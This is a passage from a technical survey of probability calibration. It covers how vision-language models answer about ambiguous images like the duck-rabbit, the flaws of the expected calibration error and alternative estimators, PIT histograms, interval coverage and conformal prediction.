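To see whether full answers named both animals, the researchers used *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial answers as it extends them token by token. Near the angle where the two animals were equally probable, answers naming more than one animal had about 10% of the probability in LLaVA-1.5-7B and less in the other four models. For matched pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, such answers had at least 98%. The models could therefore list two animals and normally did so when the picture contained two.

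The investigators also asked how many objects were in the picture. The answers suggest an explanation:

| Picture | Probability of answering "1" | Share of answers naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| Generated duck-rabbits | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Raven-bear, three models | 0.18–0.60 | 43–51% |
| Raven-bear, the other two models | 0.84–0.94 | 0% |
| Duck beside rabbit | 0.00–0.03 | 98–100% |

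The raven-bear is a *figure-ground* image, in which one animal's outline forms the background of the other. It is easier to see as two things than the duck-rabbit, where the same lines form both animals. Three models often named both animals in the raven-bear, and these models were less likely than the others to count a single object.

Takatsuki and colleagues replaced the internal representation of one small part of the ambiguous image with that of the corresponding part of the two-animal picture. In a few places, this raised both the probability of counting "2" and the probability of continuing the answer with "and", which supports a link between the two. Counting can't be the whole explanation, because in one model some replacements affected the "and" without affecting the count.

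Telling the models "There are two animals" raised the share of answers that named more than one animal to between 37% and 56% in two of them, but hardly changed it in three others.

### Both readings inside the model

A model that names only the duck may still have detected the rabbit. Takatsuki and colleagues found evidence of this in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they translated the model's internal representation of each part of the drawing into words, some parts gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Setting the representations for one animal to zero reduced that animal's probability in the answer to almost nothing.

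In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) looked for both readings in the vision part of LLaVA-1.6-7B, using a wider range of images. Agate used 65,536 candidate features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. For each reading, Agate selected 15 features that separated, for example, plain ducks from plain rabbits. Both sets were active together for 50 of 69 bistable images, including all 12 duck-rabbits, although their captions mostly named a duck.

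The test for "active" was lenient. A set of features counted as active if its average activity exceeded the median for plain pictures of the opposite reading, so about half of all plain duck pictures would count as activating the rabbit features. The results for the duck-rabbits and the Necker cubes (13 of 14) are well above half, but the result for the face-vase images (7 of 16) is not. Agate also notes that the study covers one model and lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features.

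Changing the question gives a simpler demonstration. Agate collected 40 captions for each of 83 images, using neutral requests such as "What is in this image?" For ten images, at least 95% of the captions favored neither reading, describing a Necker cube, for instance, as a wireframe drawing of a cube. When the question offered two readings, LLaVA picked one for each of the ten images. Its answers split about evenly between the readings on the three Necker cubes and at least 70 to 30 on the other seven. LLaVA encodes the picture without using the question, so the difference must arise in the language part.

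Agate then tried to change the captions by strengthening one reading's features in the vision part. With the rabbit features strengthened, at most 4 of the 12 duck-rabbits got a rabbit caption. For seven drawings that can show a young or an old woman, no setting produced a caption with either reading. Agate concludes that the choice of reading happens after the vision part. The failure on the young and old women fits this, but Agate may also have strengthened the wrong features.

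### What an even split leaves out

Suppose a model gives "duck" a probability of 0.45, "rabbit" 0.45 and "a duck and a rabbit" 0.10. A single answer, taken as a point estimate, will most likely name only one animal and would not show that the other was equally probable. A hundred independent answers would show the roughly even split. These probabilities could be well calibrated as forecasts of what people first report seeing, but 0.10 would be far too low as the probability that both readings are present in the figure.

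Asking a model repeatedly doesn't help if its distribution is too narrow. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a misleading picture of a bag that a model called a "pouch" every time. When they altered the picture slightly, the answers included "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". Identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a picture is clear. Rewording the question also varied the answers, but the changes depended more on the wording than on the picture. Varying the picture seems the better test, though an answer that changes easily may also mean that the model is fragile.

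The probability of the first word can also be misleading. In Takatsuki and colleagues' pictures of a duck beside a rabbit, the most probable first word was duck-related at every angle, because the model named the rabbit afterwards. Someone who looked only at the first word's probabilities would conclude that the picture showed just a duck. To get a distribution over readings, one has to add up the probabilities of complete answers with the same meaning.

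A correct 50/50 split over labels doesn't show the reason for the split. A badly blurred photograph of an animal might get the same split as the duck-rabbit drawing, even though the animal was either a duck or a rabbit. Pairs of labels from different people can separate ambiguity from a model's ignorance, but they can't distinguish the photograph from the drawing if everyone has to guess what the photograph shows.

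Separate yes-or-no probabilities would distinguish the ambiguous drawing from the unclear photograph. For the drawing, a good model might give 0.98 to "can be seen as a duck" and 0.97 to "can be seen as a rabbit", because both readings are correct. For the photograph, it might give 0.5 each to "the animal was a duck" and "the animal was a rabbit", because there was only one animal and the model can't tell which. Researchers could check the first pair against people's answers and the second against a record of which animal was there.

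### Famous pictures and current models

Many bistable images are famous and widely explained online, so a model that answers "this is the duck-rabbit illusion" may have recognised the drawing without working out both readings from its lines. Ullman (2024) tested this in *The Illusion-Illusion* with look-alikes that contain no illusion, such as an ordinary duck in place of the duck-rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, then among the leading models, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions.

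These models are now old, and most experiments on bistable images have used small open models. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested the current models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions, such as equal lines that look unequal. Watanabe left out ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer, but two of the results are relevant to them.

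Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, but 87% to 89% of the time when asked how the picture looks, even after the prompt had stated the truth. A distribution over answers to one question can therefore be a poor guide to the answers to another question about the same picture.

Watanabe also found that the models' answers still depend partly on recognizing the figure. The Kanizsa figure consists of notched discs that make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of answers. For several other illusions, though, the answers reversed when Watanabe reversed the parts that cause the effect.

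A current model's answer to the classic duck-rabbit is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar ambiguous picture. A better test would use new drawings and ask enough people what they saw first and whether they can see each animal. The model would answer the same two questions, so each of its probabilities could be compared with the share of people who gave that answer.

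## Measuring calibration error for yes-or-no and class predictions

The usual plot for comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies is the *reliability diagram*, and the usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the ECE as by far the most common measure of calibration.

The methods in this section start from a list of cases, each with a predicted probability f and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. With more than two classes, f is usually the probability the model gives its top class, and y is 1 if that class is correct. To check every class, we repeat the calculation for each one and average the results.

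### A reliability diagram and its ECE

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which take only three values:

| Predicted probability | Cases | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the predicted probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.90 lies below the diagonal because the model was overconfident, and the point for 0.55 lies above it. A histogram under the diagram usually shows how many cases each point represents.

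The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, which gives Murphy's reliability term, 0.007 here. Others also take the square root of that average, which gives 0.084. All three versions are called ECE.

Real models rarely make exactly the same prediction twice, so investigators sort the predictions into bins. If bin b contains n_b of the n cases, with average prediction p̄_b and observed frequency ȳ_b, then

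ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

The bins can have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or contain equal numbers of cases (*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, 2022). Roelofs, Cain and colleagues reviewed the practice in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) and found that fifteen bins of equal width were the most popular choice.

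### How binning misleads

Opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of predictions of 0.85 and 0.95, and the event occurs in 95% of the first group and 85% of the second. The average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.90, so the bin's gap is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.10. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. It also shows that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. For a recalibrated image classifier on ImageNet, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

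Chance, by contrast, raises the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 500 predictions near 0.5, split into ten bins of 50, the observed frequency in each bin has a standard error of √(0.25/50), or 0.071. The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, so the ECE averages about 0.056 even though the true error is zero. The gaps don't cancel across bins because each one counts as positive. With the same 500 cases in 100 bins of five, the ECE would average about 0.19.

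Chance inflates the ECE most for the best-calibrated models. If every prediction in the ten-bin example were too high by 0.10, the ECE would average 0.105. Halving the true error to 0.05 would reduce the average only to 0.070, and removing the error would reduce it only to 0.056. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concludes that the ECE does not reliably measure how much a model's calibration has improved.

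The ECE of 0.07 for the 100 predictions is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model that made the same predictions would have an ECE of 0.054 on average, and of 0.07 or more about 30% of the time.

### Jumps, and why no estimator is always accurate

The ECE can also jump when the predictions barely change. Take again the model that gives a probability of 0.5 to two equally common inputs, one for which the event always occurs and one for which it never does. Its ECE is 0. If the model instead gives 0.501 to the first input and 0.499 to the second, the ECE becomes 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) treats continuity as a basic requirement for a calibration measure, and the ECE does not meet it.

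The binned ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are. Ten bins of equal width have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and gives an ECE of 0.499. With fifteen bins, the middle one runs from 0.467 to 0.533, so it contains both predictions and the ECE stays at 0.

A better choice of bins can't solve the problem in general, because no method can estimate the ECE accurately for every model and data set. If no predicted value repeats, we can't tell from the outcomes whether the event has the predicted probability each time or is certain at some values and impossible at the others. For predictions close to 0.5, the squared ECE is 0 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second, so an estimator that gives the same answer in both must be wrong by about 0.125 or more in one of them.

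*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the general result that if a model's predictions can take every value in some interval around c, any estimator has an expected error of at least c(1 − c)/2 for some distribution of the data, however large the sample.

It would be bizarre for an event to be certain when a model predicts 0.5001 and impossible when it predicts 0.5002. We can rule this out by assuming either that the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction or that it never falls as the prediction rises. The alternatives to the ordinary ECE either make such an assumption or measure something slightly different.

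### Equal-sized bins with a correction

The highest probability a classifier gives for each case is often close to 1, so with bins of equal width, most cases fall in the top bin and the others are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and simulated data from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width for every binned method they tried.

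For squared gaps, there is also a simple correction for chance. It subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of the part that sampling error alone would produce:

Σ (n_b/n) [(p̄_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

For the 50 predictions of 0.90, the squared gap falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067. The squared gaps for the other two groups become slightly negative, and the total falls from 0.0070 to 0.0008. The square roots of these totals are 0.084 and 0.028, so most of the apparent error could be due to chance.

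Kumar and colleagues took this correction from meteorology and proved that it reduces the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value. That number grows with the number of bins B for the uncorrected formula, but only with √B for the corrected one. The proof applies to a model whose outputs take B values. If bins pool different predictions, opposite errors can still cancel, so Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing a model's outputs with bin averages before anyone uses them. This makes the error measurable but loses some detail.

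Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins by starting with two equal-sized bins and adding more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. In their simulations of real classifiers, the average size of this method's bias was about 30% lower than that of the correction with 15 bins. For perfectly calibrated models, though, the correction was less biased.

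The choice of estimator also affected which recalibration method looked best. One study used each estimator to pick the best of three methods for each of ten classifiers. The study's own estimator made the same choice as a reference based on fitted curves for seven classifiers, and the ordinary ECE did so for three.

### Isotonic regression

Another solution is to let the data determine the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. Its method sorts the cases by prediction and groups those that have the same prediction. It then merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher prediction has the lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

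In the example with 100 predictions, the groups' frequencies of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80 already rise, so the method leaves them unchanged. If 15 of the 20 predictions of 0.55 had been correct, that group's frequency would have been 0.75, above the next group's 0.70. The method would then have merged the two groups into one with a frequency of 36/50, or 0.72.

Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the isotonic diagram with 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The same forecasts gave very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the 10-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25. The isotonic diagram has no such spike and requires no choice of bins.

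They measure error the way Siegert computes reliability, using each group's frequency as the corrected forecast. With the Brier score, the error for the 100 predictions is 0.007, the same as the average squared gap.

If the assumption holds, the estimated curve approaches the true one as the sample grows. When predictions vary continuously, the curve's error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. On a finite sample, the error measure tends to be too high because the method fits the curve to the same outcomes it uses for scoring.

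### Smoothing over nearby predictions

Bins treat 0.499 and 0.501 as completely different if a boundary separates them. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) avoid boundaries by spreading each case's error over nearby predictions:

smECE_σ = ∫ | (1/n) Σᵢ K_σ(t, fᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ) | dt,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The kernel K_σ(t, fᵢ) is a bell curve in t, centred on the prediction fᵢ with standard deviation σ. Any part of the curve that would fall below 0 or above 1 is reflected back inside. Errors of opposite sign cancel if their predictions are within about σ of each other.

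The measure falls as σ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ that equals the resulting smECE, which, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes, a computer can find quickly by binary search. (This SmoothECE is unrelated to Leznik's SMECE for label shares.)

For the 100 predictions, SmoothECE is about 0.07, the same as the ECE, because 0.55 and 0.90 are too far apart for their errors to cancel. For the model that predicts 0.499 and 0.501, SmoothECE is about 0.02, while the ECE is 0.499.

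SmoothECE indicates roughly how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. The smallest average move that would suffice is called the *distance from calibration*. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the predictions can be made perfectly calibrated by moving them, partly at random, by an average of at most smECE_σ + σ, which is twice the reported value. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues point out that no finite number of samples is enough to estimate the distance from calibration itself. SmoothECE gives upper and lower bounds on it.

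The ECE and SmoothECE can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The SmoothECE is small because moving both predictions to 0.5 changes them by only 0.001 on average. The ECE of 0.499 reflects how much more useful the predictions would be if they were relabelled as 1 and 0.

### Comparing neighbouring cases

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, *rankECE*, also needs no bins. Sort the cases by prediction, subtract each prediction from its outcome, multiply each difference by the next one in the list, and divide the sum by n:

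rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ₊₁).

Suppose four cases have predictions of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 and outcomes of 1, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting each prediction from its outcome gives 0.40, −0.61, 0.38 and 0.37. The three products of neighboring differences add up to −0.335, and dividing by the four cases gives a rankECE of −0.084. A negative value can only be due to chance.

The method works because neighbouring cases have nearly the same prediction but independent outcomes. If the true frequency at that prediction is 0.10 below it, the outcome minus the prediction averages −0.10 for each case, and the product of the two differences averages 0.01, the squared gap. Chance deviations in the two outcomes are independent and average zero, so they add nothing to the product on average.

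The expected value of rankECE is never above the squared ECE, and it falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. It can fall below the squared binned error for K bins by at most 4K/n. Chatterjee and Barber prove without further assumptions that the estimate from a single sample of 10,000 cases has at least a 95% chance of being within about 0.031 of its expected value. This guarantee is loose, because a constant gap of 0.02 gives a squared ECE of only 0.0004.

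In simulations with a known curve of true frequencies, rankECE always came closer to the squared ECE than binned estimates that used 10, n^(1/3), √n or n/20 bins. Ten bins missed rapid swings in the curve, and with n/20 bins the estimates stayed too high however large the sample. The results were similar for four sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, but there the "true" value was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

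### Estimating the error on held-out cases

Most of these estimates are too high because they use the same outcomes to find the gaps and to measure them. V-ECE, from Berta and colleagues, separates the two steps. For the ordinary ECE of a yes-or-no event, it works as follows:

1. Divide the test cases into five parts.
2. On four parts, fit a function g that predicts the outcome from the model's probability f.
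3. For each case in the fifth part, record y − f if g is above f, and f − y if g is below f.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth, then average.

The function g only has to predict whether each probability is too high or too low. If it is right for all 100 predictions, the cases at 0.90 contribute 45 − 40 = 5 and those at 0.55 contribute 13 − 11 = 2, which gives 7/100, or 0.07. If it gets the direction wrong for 0.55, the total is 3/100. Wrong directions lower the estimate, so its expected value is never above the true error. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected value is zero for any g. But Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with 0, which raises the average slightly.

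Keeping the overconfident and underconfident cases separate also splits the error by direction. In the example, 0.05 comes from overconfidence and 0.02 from underconfidence.

By default, g is temperature scaling refined by a series of small decision trees. Berta and colleagues tested it on 176 yes-or-no classifiers and 168 classifiers with three or more classes. To know the true calibration error, they fitted a curve to each classifier's real outcomes, treated that curve as the truth and drew new outcomes from it.

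For more than two classes, V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the four alternatives on all three measures of error. An existing kernel method overestimated the error in 99% of the tests. V-ECE usually underestimated it. Its typical estimate was about 70% of the true error when the error was measured as a distance, and 30% when that distance was squared.

The results for yes-or-no events were closer. For the squared error, V-ECE and a version with a simpler g tied as the most accurate. For the absolute error, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized bins, and a version with another simple g was slightly better than both. Methods that reuse the same outcomes were better than V-ECE at ranking models by absolute error. The main reason to prefer V-ECE for yes-or-no events is therefore that it overestimates the absolute error less often. Its variants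 did so in 13% to 34% of the tests, compared with 69% to 98% for most methods that reuse the outcomes.

### Uncertainty bands and tests

A reliability diagram needs some indication of how far its points could stray by chance. *Consistency bands* show this for a calibrated model. To compute them, draw new outcomes using the model's own probabilities, redraw the diagram, repeat this many times, and mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the results at each prediction. These are the bands for the 100 predictions:

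| Predicted probability | 90% consistency band | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.57–0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.65 |

Only the first point is outside its band. As *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes, such bands apply to each point separately, so a diagram with many points will often have a few outside. Even with three points, a calibrated model would have at least one outside its band about one time in six.

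*Confidence bands* surround the estimated curve instead and show where the true frequencies could plausibly lie. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal. Confidence bands are more useful for judging how large the miscalibration could be. Both kinds of band usually assume that cases are independent, so they would be too narrow if the data included ten scans of the same patient.

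The same simulated outcomes provide a significance test for any error measure. The p-value is the share of simulated sets for which the measure is at least as large as the observed value. For the ECE of 0.07, the p-value is about 0.30.

Chatterjee and Barber's test requires no simulation. It divides √n × rankECE by the square root of the average of f²(1 − f)², and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. This threshold is accurate for large samples. Chatterjee and Barber also give a more conservative version that is valid for samples as small as four. In their experiments, the large-sample version detected miscalibration about as often as an established kernel test and ran orders of magnitude faster.

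### How many cases a test needs

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 were reliably detectable. A direct calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose all predictions are near 0.5 and too high by the same amount. The table shows how many cases give an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level:

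| True gap | All cases pooled | Ten bins | Neighbouring cases (rankECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 410 | 3,900 |
| 0.05 | 780 | 1,600 | 62,000 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 10,000 | 2.4 million |

The first column is for a test that compares the average prediction with the overall frequency. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes (2.8 × 0.5/0.02)² cases, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of one outcome and 2.8 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The second column is for a test that divides the squared gap in each of ten equal-sized bins by its variance and adds up the results. Outcomes vary less when the probabilities are near 0.9, so the ten-bin test would need only about 3,700 cases there.

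RankECE needs far more data here because it uses only n − 1 pairs of cases. When all predictions in a bin are equal, the corrected formula for squared gaps amounts to averaging the products of differences over every pair in the bin. With 10,000 cases in ten bins, that is about five million pairs in total.

The ranking reverses if the error changes direction quickly. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's examples, the true frequency swings between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the prediction 25 times, so the squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of that, while the expected rankECE with 10,000 cases is at least 0.037. Pooling all cases would detect almost nothing. Errors that keep one direction over a wide range seem more common in practice, since an overconfident model is usually overconfident for most of its high probabilities. A test with a few equal-sized bins is therefore a sensible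 default, and rankECE is a useful second check for large data sets.

A test that detects no miscalibration is weak evidence of calibration if it used too few cases. With 500 cases, a model whose probabilities are all off by 0.05 would often pass.

### What to report

Some researchers want to drop the ECE. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) objects that it depends on arbitrary bins, gives a perfect score of 0 to a model that always predicts the overall frequency, and is not a proper score. The guide recommends the calibration part of the Brier score instead, which does not need bins.

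The first objection is right about the ordinary ECE, but the proposed replacement has much the same problem. When no prediction repeats, it still needs bins, a curve or neighbouring cases to estimate how often the event happens at each prediction. The second objection applies to every measure of calibration, because a constant forecast of the overall frequency is calibrated. This is a reason to report a proper score as well.

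Researchers who know these flaws still have reasons to use the ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports it because it is easy to interpret and allows comparison with earlier work. *JUCAL* adds that a very high value still indicates a problem. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest it also remains popular because readers can see it in the diagram as the average distance of the points from the diagonal. In tests by Berta and colleagues, 15 equal-sized bins worked well for yes-or-no events.

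The ECE seems worth keeping, provided that it is never reported alone. A useful report would include a reliability diagram with consistency bands and a histogram of the predictions, a proper score such as the Brier score or log score, and a calibration error measure with its settings. The histogram matters because a reliability diagram can look good even when the predictions hardly vary. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that two recalibration methods were much harder to compare with SmoothECE plots than with diagrams that also showed sharpness.

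The settings worth reporting with a calibration error include whether it covers the top label or every class, whether it uses absolute or squared gaps, the number and type of bins, any correction for chance, and the number of cases. It also helps to give the average error a calibrated model would have with the same predictions. For example, a result could be reported as "ECE 0.021 for the top label, with absolute gaps, 15 equal-sized bins and 10,000 cases". If the predictions were near 0.8, a calibrated model would average about 0.012 with these settings, so more than half of the 0.021 could be due to chance.

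## Checking continuous predictions and prediction intervals

When the outcome is a number, a reliability diagram can check only one threshold at a time, such as whether the temperature stays at or below 20 °C as often as predicted. But a predictive distribution gives a probability for every threshold, so the usual checks start from a number that shows where in the distribution the outcome fell.

### The probability integral transform

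Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) of an outcome y is

u = F(y).

The thermometer's bell curve has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, so a reading of 19.6 °C has a PIT of 0.21 and a reading of 20.5 °C has a PIT of 0.84.

If the forecasts are right, PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To prove this, take any p between 0 and 1 and let q be the p-quantile of the forecast F, so that F(q) = p. If F is continuous and strictly increasing, the PIT value u = F(y) is at most p exactly when y is at most q. If y really comes from F, this happens with probability F(q) = p. So P(u ≤ p) = p for every p, which is the definition of a uniform distribution. The result is the same for every such F, so we can pool PIT values from cases with completely different forecasts.

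The proof fails if the forecast gives a positive probability to a single value. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain. Every dry day then has a PIT of 0.6, which puts a spike in the histogram even if the forecast is right. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes a randomised PIT for such cases. Here it would replace 0.6 with a random number between 0 and 0.6 on each dry day.

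### Reading the histogram

*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) derives the distribution of the PIT when the forecast is wrong. The PIT's density at u is the true density divided by the predicted density, both taken at the outcome whose PIT is u. The PIT histogram is therefore high where outcomes are more common than predicted.

Suppose the forecast is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the outcomes have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. At the mean, the true density is half the predicted one, so the middle of the histogram has half the height it should have. Far from the mean, outcomes are much more common than predicted, so the ends are high. The 90% interval extends 1.64 either side of the mean, which is only 0.82 of the true standard deviation, and it covers 59% of outcomes. The table compares this with other errors:

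| Error in the forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.5 | PIT above 0.9 | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 1 instead of 2 | 26% | 5% | 26% | 59% |
| Standard deviation 2 instead of 1 | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| Mean too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 5% | 39% | 74% |

The PIT histogram is U-shaped if forecasts are too narrow and hump-shaped if they are too wide. If forecasts are biased, it slopes, rising to the right when they are too low. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) also uses the variance of the PIT, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for a uniform distribution. For the narrow forecast in the example, it is 0.148.

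A U shape can come from a mix of forecasts that are too high and too low, as well as from forecasts that are too narrow. If half of the forecasts are one standard deviation too high and the other half are one too low, about 20% of PIT values fall in each end bin, even though every forecast has the right width.

Chance also makes the bars uneven. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses the Poisson distribution, which describes random counts, to set limits for the bars. With 500 cases in ten bins, a given bin should contain between 37 and 64 cases 95% of the time if the model is calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues found 10 or 20 bins generally adequate.

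Diebold and colleagues preferred histograms to formal tests of uniformity because a test that rejects the forecasts usually doesn't show what is wrong with them. They also proved that if each forecast is right given everything that happened before it, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. If high values tend to follow high values, the forecaster has missed a pattern over time, which the histogram cannot show. They therefore recommended also plotting the correlation between successive PIT values, and between their squares and higher powers.

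### Coverage and quantile calibration

The *coverage* of an interval is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The central 90% interval contains the outcomes with a PIT between 0.05 and 0.95, so coverage summarises part of the histogram. For the forecast with standard deviation 1 and outcomes with standard deviation 2, it is too low at every level:

| Predicted coverage | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
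|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual coverage | 26% | 48% | 59% | 67% | 80% |

Checking coverage at only one level can be misleading. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest, with 5,136 forecasts each. The 90% intervals of a standard time-series model came closest to the right coverage, with 90.4% of outcomes inside them, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%. The other two methods' 50% intervals were within about one percentage point of the right coverage. Coverage also doesn't show whether the outcomes outside an interval are above or below it. In the earlier example of a forecast that is too low, nearly all of them are above it.

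*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) applied a quantile version of the reliability diagram to deep learning. For each level p, the diagram plots the share of outcomes at or below the predicted p-quantile, which is the share of PIT values up to p. For the narrow forecast, 26% of outcomes lie below the predicted 10% quantile and 74% below the predicted 90% quantile.

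They summarised the plot with a weighted sum of the squared gaps at the chosen levels. Their experiments set every weight to 1, so the sum grows with the number of levels and is comparable only between models checked at the same levels.

The same curve can correct the forecasts. The narrow forecast's 90% quantile lies 1.28 above the mean, and recalibration relabels it as the 74% quantile. The new 90% quantile lies 2.56 above the mean, which was the original forecast's 99.5% quantile. In tests on eight small data sets, recalibration reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of a Bayesian linear regression on six.

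*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) found that corrections made after training gave better calibration than penalties added to the training loss, but that the penalties offered a good compromise between calibration and sharpness.

### Forecasts that pass without using the input

A forecaster who ignores the input and always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes has uniform PIT values. The outcomes over all cases come from that distribution, so the proof applies. Gneiting and colleagues include this "climatological" forecaster in their simulation, where each day has its own mean.

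The simulation also includes a forecaster devised by the meteorologist Hamill, who is wrong every day. On a random third of days the predicted mean is 0.5 too high, on another third it is 0.5 too low, and on the rest the standard deviation is 1.3 instead of 1. The biases push PIT values towards the ends and the extra width pushes them towards the middle, so the errors almost cancel. An "unfocused" forecaster predicts an equal mixture of the right bell curve and one shifted by 1, up or down at random. All four histograms looked flat over 10,000 days, but the scores differed:

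| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The log score and the CRPS show the difference because both are strictly proper. The log scores in the top and bottom rows differ by 0.34 nats, so the ideal forecaster gave typical outcomes about 1.4 times the density that the other forecaster did.

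Width works as a comparison here only because all four forecasters have nearly the same coverage. Otherwise the narrowest intervals could simply be wrong. When a model provides only intervals, the *interval score*, which *LoBoost* (2026) uses, combines width and misses. For an interval from a to b with intended coverage 1 − α, it is

(b − a) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y is inside. For a 90% interval, each unit of distance therefore costs as much as 20 units of width. The expected score is 4.1 for the ideal forecaster and 5.8 for the climatological one. In the example where outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, it is 12.5 for the forecast with standard deviation 1 and 8.3 for the right forecast, although the right forecast's interval is twice as wide.

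Scores are also harder to exploit than calibration checks. Taylor warns in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* that forecasters could design forecasts just to pass tests based on the PIT. Coverage alone is especially easy to exploit, because someone who knows nothing could get 90% coverage by giving an unbounded interval nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time.

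### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any model into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, describe the most common version, which works as follows for 90% intervals:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and hold out n other cases.
2. For each held-out case, compute an error score, usually the absolute difference between the outcome and the prediction.
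3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, predict the interval from q below the model's prediction to q above it.

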